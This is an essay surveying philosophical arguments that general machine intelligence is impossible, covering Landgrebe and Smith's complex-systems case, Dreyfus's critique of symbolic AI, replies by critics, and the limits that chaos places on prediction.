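# Complex systems arguments that general machine intelligence cannot be built

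## What does it mean to say that general machine intelligence is impossible?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle the range of problems humans face about as well as humans do, or better. Researchers have pursued the idea since the late 1940s, and most disputes about it concern when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. A minority of philosophers, biologists and mathematicians hold that nobody will ever build such a machine, because human minds and their surroundings are complex systems. The parts, interactions and boundaries of a complex system, such as the weather or a living body, change in ways that resist exact prediction. Arguments for the minority's conclusion are impossibility arguments, and they go further than the common view that AGI is far off or very hard to build. If they are right, no amount of time or money will produce it.

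The most detailed case comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) claims that no engineer will ever produce general cognitive performance "even at the level of vertebrates such as crows", a claim that newer systems have since tested. Their earlier paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), concluded that machines cannot match even the intelligence of a bee. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the 2022 book, and Smith later wrote in *LLMs and practical knowledge* that nothing in their arguments had changed. The book's second edition (2025) kept the core argument. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), also by Landgrebe and Smith, calls their claim "modal and universal", modal because it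 concerns what can happen, regardless of what has happened so far, and universal because it covers every machine.

### Technical, physical and mathematical impossibility

Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot produce it. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it takes in. What is technically impossible can change as technology improves, and this example is already partly out of date. In December 2022, researchers at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion target than their lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the facility drew from the grid.

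Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with a law of physics. As an example, the book cites the scallop theorem, which the physicist Edward Purcell set out in 1977. In a very viscous fluid, a swimmer that only opens and closes, like a scallop's shell, ends each stroke where it began. The book states the theorem too broadly, as if it applied to every type of swimming object. It covers only back-and-forth strokes, and bacteria swim in these conditions by rotating corkscrew-shaped tails. An impossibility result rules out only what meets its conditions, so an inventor can always look for a way around them.

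Landgrebe and Smith say that they use "impossible" primarily in the mathematical sense, which requires a proof. Their book's model case is the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

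Only physical or mathematical impossibility rules out future inventions. A better laser can change what is technically possible, but it can't change the conservation of energy or the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. That is why Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without a supply of energy. We can know that such a machine will fail without examining its design. They anticipate the objection that mathematics itself may advance. They reply that the advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg judged such an advance impossible.

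The book's arguments don't fully support the comparison. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) distinguishes an epistemic "cannot" (nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems) from a logical "cannot" (no such method can exist). He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but support it with the epistemic one. They survey existing methods and find each inadequate, whereas the halting proof derives a contradiction. Perpetual motion would violate a well-confirmed law, but Rapaport finds no comparable law that AGI would violate.

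Landgrebe and Smith's own wording supports him. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they wrote that modelling human dialogue is impossible "given our current mathematics". In 2021 they allowed that suitable methods might come if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. By 2026 they accepted that a brain might be simulable in principle, but held that the models needed are unobtainable in practice. They added that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics. This last claim is about human ability, and it fits none of the book's three senses well. It could still be true. A long record of failure can justify giving up before anyone has a theorem. The Paris Academy of Sciences, for example, stopped examining designs for perpetual motion in 1775, some seventy years before physicists stated the conservation of energy in general form. But a record of failure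 supports "probably never", which is weaker than what the halting proof supports.

### What a machine would have to do

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as AGI if its level of intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans, or if it can cope with the problems of the world around humans about as adequately as humans do. An outside observer could check only the second condition, by giving the machine those problems.

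The definition of intelligence used here comes from Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher who wrote about the place of humans among the animals. For Scheler, an organism behaves intelligently if it suddenly responds in a fitting way to a novel situation, without trial and error and regardless of how many attempts it has made before. A situation is novel if it is typical neither for the species nor for the individual. The 2026 restatement defines intelligence more briefly as the brain's capacity to respond adequately "without any preparation".

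The coping clause concerns results over a wide range of problems, while Scheler's test concerns how a single result comes about. A parrot that opens an unfamiliar latch at the first attempt passes Scheler's test but is nowhere near AGI. A machine that failed a million times in practice runs and then did every job in a hospital as well as the staff would go a long way towards satisfying the coping clause, but it might still fail Scheler's test because it learned by trial and error. (Whether earlier practice should count against a machine is debatable, since the parrot's abilities also came from a great deal of trial and error, through evolution.) So showing that a machine lacks intelligence in Scheler's sense is not enough to show that it is not an AGI.

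Neither test matches the definition that Landgrebe and Smith describe as standard among AI researchers, which they take from Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent π by adding up its success over a set of environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments carry more weight. Landgrebe and Smith object that μ is a fixed description and that rewards simply accumulate step by step, whereas a predator follows its prey through surroundings that change as both of them move. They prefer the roboticist Rodney Brooks's criterion for simple animals, which is the ability to move about in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. This seems inconsistent with their earlier work. In 2019 they rejected another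 definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, because it would make a roundworm with 302 neurons intelligent for reproducing in a compost heap. The worm seems to meet Brooks's criterion too.

Other writers define general intelligence by the tasks a system can do. The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) quotes and disputes a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Whether a machine meets that definition depends largely on which tasks are counted and how often each one comes up. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses theorems to argue that the term has no definite meaning without a specified range of tasks, their relative frequency and a limit on resources. If that is correct, the problem applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts, since "no machine will ever be generally intelligent" leaves out the same details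 as "this machine is generally intelligent". The coping clause specifies a range, the problems of the human world, but leaves their weighting open.

### Clocks, weather and trained networks

A mathematical model is a set of equations or rules for working out how part of the world behaves. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers execute algorithms and algorithms implement models, so if nobody can obtain an adequate model of a behaviour, no amount of computing will reproduce it. They state that this limit does not depend on speed or hardware.

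Landgrebe and Smith next distinguish logic systems from complex systems. Explicit equations or rules can predict a logic system almost exactly, meaning that the model's errors are no larger than those of the measuring instruments. A pendulum clock, for example, keeps the same parts, can be described by a handful of quantities, and runs the same way when moved to another room. An engineer can study it apart from its surroundings, as the anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out about clockwork in general. The weather is a complex system, and nobody can isolate a storm in this way. A warm sea feeds the storm, the storm cools the sea, and a difference too small to measure today can decide whether it rains next week. This sensitivity to small differences is one of the seven marks of a complex system that Landgrebe and Smith list.

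Complicated things need not be complex in this sense. GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion adjustable numbers, but Landgrebe and Smith class it as a logic system because it runs on a computer and so is identical to some algorithm. The same object can also be both kinds of system. They note that a steam engine is a logic system in how it drives the wheels and a complex system in how energy dissipates in its boiler. Whether something counts as complex, including the brain, therefore depends partly on which of its behaviours a person wants to predict.

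Complex systems supposedly cannot be given a "synoptic and adequate" model. A synoptic model covers the whole system, and an adequate one predicts accurately enough for its purpose. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems are possible, and count weather forecasts and language models among them.

The machines at issue today are mostly neural networks. A neural network is an algorithm made of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a result. Its behaviour depends on the weights, or parameters, which nobody writes by hand. Landgrebe and Smith use a spam filter as an illustration. Developers collect emails, x₁ to xₙ, and the users' verdicts on them, y₁ to yₙ. The network f predicts a verdict for each email, a loss function ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average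 loss, (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The result is a very long equation that turns an email into a verdict. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network with billions of parameters, and its basic training task is to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing. It writes by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Developers usually train it further on people's preferences between answers and on tasks whose results a program can check. Landgrebe and Smith regard the finished equation as closely tied to the data that produced it, and expect it to go wrong on inputs that differ in kind from that data.

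### The argument, premise by premise

One more pair of terms decides how the argument reads. To simulate a system is to reproduce what it does, by whatever internal means. To emulate it is to reproduce what it does by reproducing its inner workings. A pocket calculator simulates a schoolchild's multiplication, since it gets the same products by another route; a program that carried digits from column to column as the child does would emulate it. Rapaport draws the line in much this way, with emulation requiring the same algorithm and perhaps even the same data structures. Landgrebe and Smith use "emulation" more loosely, for the imitation of one thing's behaviour by another. In paraphrase, the argument in the foreword of their book runs:

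- A1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology whose intelligence is at least comparable to that of humans.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system as the source of thought) in software.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
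- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid. B2 and B3 imply that nobody can have a predictive model of the human neurocognitive system. Under B1, emulation requires such a model, so B4 follows. Under A1 and A2, AGI requires emulation, so C follows. Anyone who rejects C therefore has to reject at least one of A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3. If A2 holds only for the methods that engineers know today, C is reduced to the claim that those methods will not produce an AGI.

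The argument is also valid only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout, and several of these terms, including "intelligence", can easily shift. A1 is supposed to follow from the definition of AGI, but that definition has two alternatives and A1 includes only one of them. A machine that copes with the human world without being intelligent in Scheler's sense would be an AGI by definition and a counterexample to A1. Reading "intelligence" in A1 as the ability to cope removes this counterexample, but then the argument no longer uses Scheler's sense of the word.

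The word "emulation" raises a larger difficulty. In the strict sense, B1 is plausible, because copying the inner workings of a brain surely takes a detailed model of them, but then A2 needs a reason why copying should be the only way. In the loose sense, A2 requires little more than human-like behaviour, but B1 becomes harder to defend, since developers train networks to imitate behaviour without holding any theory of the system that produced it. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the trained network is itself an implicit model. The argument then depends on B2 and on how good a model has to be. Rapaport takes them to demand perfection. They have replied that their argument does not require a perfect model and that the mathematics for an adequate one is missing.

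Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, finds another ambiguity in the same word. Forecasters can't predict to the square mile where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Copying one person's mind would be like predicting where that particular hurricane will land. An AGI would only have to be another instance of the type "system with human-level intelligence", which may not have to be as complex as a human. C could therefore be false even if B2 were true of every individual brain.

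"Complex system" must mean the same thing in B2 and B3. Rapaport observes that the book comes close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. On that definition, B2 is true by stipulation, and the argument depends on showing, for B3, that the brain is such a system in the respects that matter for intelligence. If complex systems are instead defined by the seven physical marks, B3 is much easier to accept, but B2 needs proof.

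An earlier version of the argument avoids some of these difficulties. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith reasoned that no mathematical model of the behaviour in human dialogue is possible, so no program can implement one. Since an AGI would have to master dialogue, they concluded that there can be no AGI. This argument does not require an AGI to copy the brain. It is also easier to test, because a machine that could handle open-ended conversation competently would refute it directly. The 2022 version adds an intermediate claim about the only possible route to AGI. It also uses C to deny the "Singularity", a supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human control. Landgrebe and Smith argue that an AI would have to persuade people to help it before it could set off such a process, and that only an AGI could do that.

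Other impossibility arguments reach C without B2. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his on skilled bodily coping, people's ability to handle situations without following rules. Other arguments are based on the way organisms continually produce and maintain themselves. On this view, only a being that does this has needs, and therefore problems, of its own. Still others use proven limits on what formal procedures can establish. In 1961, for example, J. R. Lucas applied Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to the mind. Against Professional Philosophy's *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025) ranks his argument as the most mathematically rigorous of its kind.

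## What did Dreyfus argue, and how has it held up?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at Berkeley. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked him to assess Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on problem-solving programs. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared such forecasts with the results. He found early successes followed by very slow progress in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

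Dreyfus attributed the slowdown to a difference between how people and programs think. A chess program of the time listed its possible moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in chess and 7 in checkers. At those averages, looking six moves ahead means considering 729 million (30⁶) sequences in chess and about 118,000 (7⁶) in checkers. Programmers had to cut most of the chess sequences without losing the good ones.

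Human players seem to avoid this search. Dreyfus examined what one chess player said aloud during a game. The player first noticed that a rook was undefended, and only then worked through moves one by one. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in". He thought that cues from the whole board, at the edge of awareness, make one area look promising. He asked why a player who had found the rook by a fast unconscious search would then switch to a slow conscious one. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, answered that introspection reveals little about mechanisms. For example, a clear sky looks like a smooth expanse of blue, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells.

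### Four assumptions about minds and facts

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that researchers stayed confident through these setbacks because they took four assumptions for granted. The biological assumption is that neurons work as on/off switches, so the brain is already a digital computer. Neurons fire in all-or-nothing bursts, but a burst is a digital symbol only if each one stands for a step in the processing. If the rate of firing matters instead, the brain works with a continuous quantity, and Dreyfus cited neuroscientists who had come to think so. He added that even a digital brain might be a vast net of randomly connected neurons. A computer could simulate such a net, but the program would contain no rules of thumb about chess or logic.

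The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information by following formal rules. Newell and Herbert Simon tested this by comparing what people said while solving logic problems with the steps of their program, the General Problem Solver. Dreyfus concentrated on the mismatches. One person applied two forms of a rule at once, where the program needed a separate cycle for each, and also went back to correct an earlier step, which had no counterpart in the program. Newell and Simon suggested adding a little hindsight to the program. Dreyfus compared this to ancient astronomers adding epicycles to save their theory. The mismatches show that this program was a poor model of this person, but a better program might have matched.

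The epistemological assumption is weaker and so harder to refute. It is only that some set of rules describes people's behaviour well enough for a machine to reproduce it, even if people follow no rules in their heads. Dreyfus gave the example of cyclists, who stay upright by riding along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed, though few of them know this. His main objection came from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule is useful only to someone who can tell when it applies. If that takes a second rule, the second rule needs a third, and so on without end. He argued that people can stop this regress because they already understand the situation they are in, whereas a computer can stop it only by starting from data that need no interpretation.

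The ontological assumption is that everything a mind needs to know about the world can be broken down into facts that mean the same in every context. Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI research at MIT, estimated that 100,000 facts would be enough for sensible behaviour in ordinary situations, and a million, properly organised, for a very great intelligence. He invited doubters to multiply these figures by ten. Dreyfus replied that facts get their significance from the situation. The computer scientist John McCarthy, for example, had proposed treating "being at home" as a physical state. But someone in the backyard is at home, and someone standing in a newly bought house before the furniture arrives is not yet at home there. The Cyc project, led by Douglas Lenat, was a rough test of Minsky's estimate. From 1984 it paid people to write down common-sense knowledge in logical form, and it passed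 ten million statements without producing a general intelligence.

None of these objections depends on the mathematics of complex systems. Dreyfus accepted that the nervous system obeys physics and chemistry, and that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations describing it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument, by contrast, depends on the premise that nobody can obtain such equations. Dreyfus doubted only that the simulation was feasible, and cited the physicist Hans Bremermann's limit on computation, 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of computer. This doubt is weak as it stands, because at that limit a computer weighing as much as a brain could process roughly 10²⁴ bits a second for every atom in the brain, and Dreyfus did not show that a simulation would need more.

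### Skilled coping and the relevance problem

Dreyfus took his alternative from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who tried to describe everyday experience without assuming that people first take in bare facts and then interpret them. Skilled coping means handling a familiar situation well without having to think about it. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) describes a person leaving a room as simply responding to the possibility of going out. The person does not usually observe a door, recall that doors are for going through and decide to use it. Heidegger's own example was a hammer. A database entry that lists a hammer's function as hammering leaves out nails, building and the skill of using a hammer.

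Merleau-Ponty added an account of the body's role. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without calculating the best distance. He thought people feel a slight tension when they are badly placed and move to reduce it, so they don't need a description of the ideal position. Practice also changes what they perceive. Someone who has lived in a city for years can see which street to take without working out a route.

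Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that rules belong to the early stages of learning. A beginner changes gear at a speed the instructor has named, while an experienced driver does it by feel, earlier or later depending on the hill and the load. Writing down the expert's behaviour as rules would mean listing every circumstance that could make a difference and how to recognise each one, which leads to the regress again. Experts' unawareness of any rules would not be enough by itself to show that they use none, since people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

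Coping interested Dreyfus as a critic of AI because it seems to avoid the relevance problem, the problem of telling which of countless facts matter in a situation without checking them all. In one of his examples, a classroom gets too warm, and the teacher turns to the windows and pays no attention to the chalk dust in the corners. A robot teacher with 1,000 stored facts about the same room would have to work out, whenever something changed, which facts still held and which needed updating. This version of the relevance problem is known as the frame problem. Opening the windows, for example, does not change the writing on the blackboard, but it may blow papers off a desk.

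A computer can easily check 1,000 facts one at a time, but facts often matter only in combination. An open window is a problem if it is raining and the exam papers are underneath. A thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The programmer can add a rule to open the windows when the room is hot. But the rule needs an exception for a listening test with roadworks outside, and the robot then needs a way to recognise a listening test. Minsky proposed "frames", stored descriptions of typical situations that list what normally matters in them. Dreyfus objected that the robot would have to choose the right frame first. If the classroom is serving as a polling station today, the robot needs to know that before it can decide which facts are relevant.

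In 1965 Dreyfus described a bet on a horse race, in which it might matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has quarrelled with the owner. He argued that a program that considered every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored some of them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert stressed in reply that people misjudge relevance too, and that any human being will sometimes do worse than another. Dreyfus's argument rules out a machine that never overlooks anything, which nobody needs. To cope with the human world about as well as people do, a machine has to judge relevance about as reliably as they do.

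### What he said about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". People often credit him with the stronger claim that computers would never play good chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter reprinted the game with his 1965 sentence as the only comment. According to Papert, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

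Dreyfus was right about that sentence. He had also allowed that a machine could in principle calculate the whole game, and in 1972 he called it an empirical question how far programs using rules of thumb could go in games like chess. But Papert was right that Dreyfus was not just commenting on the programs of the day. The 1965 report says that significant progress in the group of activities that includes chess "must await computers of an entirely different sort" and that "the boundary is near". In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that MacHack had stopped improving, and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers. These predictions were proved wrong in 1997, when Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, thirty years after Herbert Simon's deadline.

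Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, so its win did little to answer Dreyfus's point about zeroing in. He had said in 1972 that chess programs needed something like a master's way of seeing promising and threatening areas of the board, and he could not see how a digital machine would get it. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to choose moves without looking ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. The network had learned from positions scored by a conventional search program, but during a game it only zeroes in, which Dreyfus thought a digital computer could not do.

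Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. A task beyond the computers of the 1960s might still be possible on a machine with a thousand or a million times their capacity. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from a few small ones, and treated the failure of one method as evidence that no method would work. This criticism has held up very well. A single AI chip now performs more than a billion times as many operations per second as the computer that ran MacHack.

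McCarthy (1986) was also unpersuaded by the argument from slow progress. He accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history of the field as roughly correct, though incomplete, but added that his own plan for giving programs common sense had seemed difficult to him when he proposed it in 1958. Researchers who expected a hard scientific problem had no reason to take decades of slow progress as a sign that it was impossible to solve.

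### Machines that learn

In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig object that Dreyfus's argument counts against only one way of programming computers. They joke that a book called *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do* might have had less impact. In their view, AI researchers have since made progress by designing systems to handle many of the difficulties he raised, including background knowledge, uncertainty and learned skill.

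Their objection fits the 1972 book well. In it, Dreyfus asked whether a computer might start out like a child and gradually learn its way to intelligence. He doubted it, but said the question went beyond the psychology and computer techniques of the time, and that his arguments concerned attempts to program a fully formed adult mind.

The objection does not apply to his later work. Research on neural networks revived in the 1980s, and in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the field as returning to an old choice between two opposed visions of computers, as systems for manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world or as systems for imitating the brain. By 1992, when MIT Press published a new edition of his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus regarded the symbolic approach as a failure. A trained network needs neither a list of facts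 nor rules for applying rules, so it avoids the regress.

His worry was now generalisation. A network has to treat new cases like the old ones they resemble, but any two things resemble each other in some respect, so he asked what would make a network pick the respects that matter to people. The brothers told a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to detect tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus suspected that a machine would share people's sense of what is similar only if it shared something of their needs and bodies. This objection can apply to any machine that learns, so Russell and Norvig's joke does not answer it. But unlike the regress, it gives no reason to think the difficulty is permanent, since more varied examples can remove a misleading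 cue such as shadows.

By 2007 Dreyfus was discussing what a successful approach might look like. Rodney Brooks at MIT had built insect-like robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored model of the world. His colleague Phil Agre had written a program called Pengi that played a video game by responding to possibilities for action. Dreyfus welcomed both projects, but thought they avoided the relevance problem by fixing in advance what could matter to the robot or program. He found more promise in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who had recorded activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell.

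In Freeman's account, when a hungry rabbit finds food by sniffing, the connections between neurons that fired together grow stronger. The next time it smells something similar, activity across the whole region settles into a stable pattern, or attractor, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The pattern corresponds to what the smell means to the rabbit, such as food, rather than to the chemicals in the air. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the others also shift. Dreyfus thought this could explain how a brain picks out what is relevant without searching through stored facts.

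This brought him close to the complex systems arguments, but he drew nearly the opposite lesson. Landgrebe and Smith see a barrier in the brain's dynamics, while Dreyfus looked to them for a better kind of AI and reported that Freeman had already programmed his model on a computer. For Dreyfus, the main remaining obstacle was the body. Things would matter to the machine as they do to people only if its program included a cultural background and a detailed model of a body like theirs, with its needs, pleasures, pains and ways of moving. He thought such computers had no chance of being built in the real world, but this was a judgement about feasibility and he didn't prove it. His grounds for hope are also weak, because recognising a smell is much simpler than managing a classroom, and Dreyfus said that time would tell whether Freeman was right.

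### Language models, bodies and know-how

Dreyfus ended his 1972 book with a table of intelligent activities and the kinds of program suited to each. For translating natural language in context, guessing riddles, recognising distorted patterns and solving open-ended problems, he entered "None". Language models now do all of these on digital computers. He had borrowed a test case from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, in which Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work out that "pen" here means an enclosure for children. Dreyfus added that knowing the sizes of boxes and pens is not enough to settle the meaning, because in a spy film the same words might refer to a writing pen.

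A language model handles the sentence by a method that neither of them foresaw. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, and adjusts each list many times in the light of the others. To adjust the list for "pen", the network gives every word j in view a score sⱼ, calculated from the two words' lists, and turns the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

It then mixes in information from the other words in proportion to their weights. "Toy" and "box" can push the meaning of "pen" towards the enclosure, and an earlier mention of spies can push it towards the writing tool. No programmer writes a rule about the sizes of pens, since the numbers used to calculate the scores come from training.

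Dreyfus was therefore wrong to say that a digital computer could not pick out what is relevant in a text without checking a list of facts. He had considered two ways such a machine could work, by applying logical rules to facts about the world or by solving the physical equations of a brain. A trained network does neither. Its success also supports his criticism of symbolic AI, since the models learned common sense from examples after people had spent decades trying to write it down.

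Language models also count against his later claim about the body. They have no body and no model of one, yet they can discuss what to do in an overheated classroom and take into account the exam papers under the window. A defender can plausibly reply that their sense of what matters comes from training text written by people with bodies. But then text can pass on much of that sense to a machine without a body, which Dreyfus's account gave no reason to expect.

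The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived the argument in *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020). He held that deep learning had produced impressive systems for particular purposes without bringing general intelligence much closer. He also argued that general intelligence is impossible for computers in principle, because much human knowledge is tacit and computers, having no body, childhood or culture, "are not in the world". His assessment of deep learning has dated quickly, since a single language model now does many kinds of work that once took separate systems. His argument from tacit knowledge is incomplete, because people acquire such knowledge by growing up in a culture, but it does not follow that there is no other way to acquire enough of it to do the same things.

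Barry Smith applies the point about skill to language models. In *LLMs and practical knowledge* he argues that practical know-how leaves no training data. For example, a joiner who planes a sticking door until it closes leaves no record of how hard to press. This is a good objection to the idea that a machine could become a joiner by reading alone. It is weaker against machines in general, because text is not the only kind of data. Engineers can record a person guiding a robot's arm, or let a robot practise in a simulator or on the real task and learn from the results.

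According to an amused Papert, Dreyfus argued in 1967 that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play table tennis. In 2024 a table tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained largely in simulation, won 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. It beat every beginner and lost to every advanced player. The robot learned a kind of skilled coping without written instructions, but the table, the ball and the aim of the game never change. No robot yet copes with unfamiliar homes and workplaces as dependably as people do. Dreyfus's account of skill helps to explain why such work is hard to automate, and Smith's point about missing data helps to explain why robots have improved more slowly than language models. Better ways of collecting data and practising could narrow both gaps, so neither point shows that robots will never catch up.

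## Can a complex system be modelled well enough to build one?

Landgrebe and Smith's case, unlike Dreyfus's, depends on premise B2, that nobody can build a predictive mathematical model of a complex system.

The strength of B2's claim depends on how accurate a model has to be. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) quotes the book's definition of "adequate", which is fairly lenient. An adequate model can be almost exact, with errors too small for an experiment to detect, or approximate, as long as its errors don't affect the job it has to do. A tide table that is ten minutes out is adequate for a swimmer but perhaps not for the pilot of a deep tanker. So assessing B2 requires knowing what the model is for.

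### Seven properties

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems. A system needs only one of them to count as complex, and organisms have all seven.

In evolutionary change, a system gains or loses parts, or its parts start doing new things. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a child who learns to walk, swim or play tag. Physicists describe a system by a fixed list of quantities, and its phase space is the set of all combinations of values those quantities can take. A model of a crawling baby has no quantity for length of stride, so it cannot describe the child's walking. One objection is that the modeller chooses the list. A description of the child as a very large number of particles would need no new kinds of quantity when she starts to walk. But nobody could measure a person at that level. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles.

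Element-dependent interactions depend on which parts are involved. One law of gravity covers every pair of planets, but a model of a cell needs a great many separate rules, most of which have to come from experiments. For example, human cells have more than 500 kinds of kinase, an enzyme that takes a phosphate group from the fuel molecule ATP and attaches it to a particular protein, and each kind has its own targets.

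In force overlay, several of the four basic forces (gravity, electromagnetism, and the strong and weak nuclear forces) act together. All four contribute to the slow churning of rock inside the Earth, because radioactive decay supplies much of the heat. The book says there is no exact way to model how the forces combine. Geophysicists avoid this problem by treating the decay as a heat source, without modelling the atomic nuclei.

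In a non-ergodic process, the average over one long history differs from the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a school playground, where patterns form and then change for any number of reasons. Someone who followed one child for a year would not learn what the other children do. Similarly, a model's averages from one record may be a poor guide to another case, which matters most for machines that learn from records.

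Drivenness means that a supply of energy keeps a system from settling into a resting state. A cup of coffee left on a table cools to room temperature, and anyone can predict that without tracking its molecules. But water on a lit stove keeps churning, and a body keeps going as long as it has food. To model systems like these, the modeller has to follow the process itself, because there is no final resting state to predict.

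Context dependence means that a system behaves differently in different surroundings. A housefly flies competently around a room but erratically behind a window pane, so a model based on flies in the open will fail to predict how a fly behaves at the window.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences between two starting states grow until the two histories have nothing in common. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer mentions the double pendulum, one rod hinged to the end of another, which is chaotic with only two moving parts. Chaos limits how far ahead a model can predict, and that limit is easy to calculate. The other six properties make a model harder to write or quicker to go out of date, but they don't set a calculable limit on how good it can be.

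### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Suppose that a weather forecast starts with an error of one millionth of the largest error it could have, and that errors double every two days. After t days the error is

e(t) = 10⁻⁶ × 2^(t/2)

Suppose a forecast starts with a relative error of 10⁻⁶ that doubles about every two days. Twenty doublings multiply the error by about a million, so after about 40 days it is as large as the quantity being forecast. If instruments improve a thousandfold, the starting error falls to 10⁻⁹, which allows ten more doublings, or about 20 more days. A further thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days.

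Real forecasters start with much larger errors. At the same rate, an error of 1% grows to 100% in about 13 days, which is close to the two weeks that meteorologists usually give as the limit for day-by-day forecasts. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the limit is harder to extend than this calculation implies. Errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each further refinement in measurement extends the forecast by less.

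A chaotic system can still be predictable enough for some purposes. Landgrebe and Smith class the solar system, considered only as bodies moving under gravity, as a logic system, but Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that its inner planets move chaotically. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to about 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 100 million. The solar system can therefore be predicted well enough to plan a space mission, though not over geological time. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, cites NASA's DART mission, which deliberately hit an asteroid, as evidence that people can often find a good enough approximation when they need one. He accepts elsewhere that this is an easy case, because the list of bodies involved does not change.

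When the path is lost, long-run statistics may still be predictable. A simple example is to take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. On average, errors double at each step, so someone who knows the first number to one part in a million can't say where the sequence will be after about 20 steps. But for almost every starting number, the share of time that the sequence spends below a value a approaches

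(2/π) · arcsin(√a)

For a = 1/4, this is exactly one third. So about a third of the first million numbers will be below 1/4, even though nobody can predict whether the thousandth will be.

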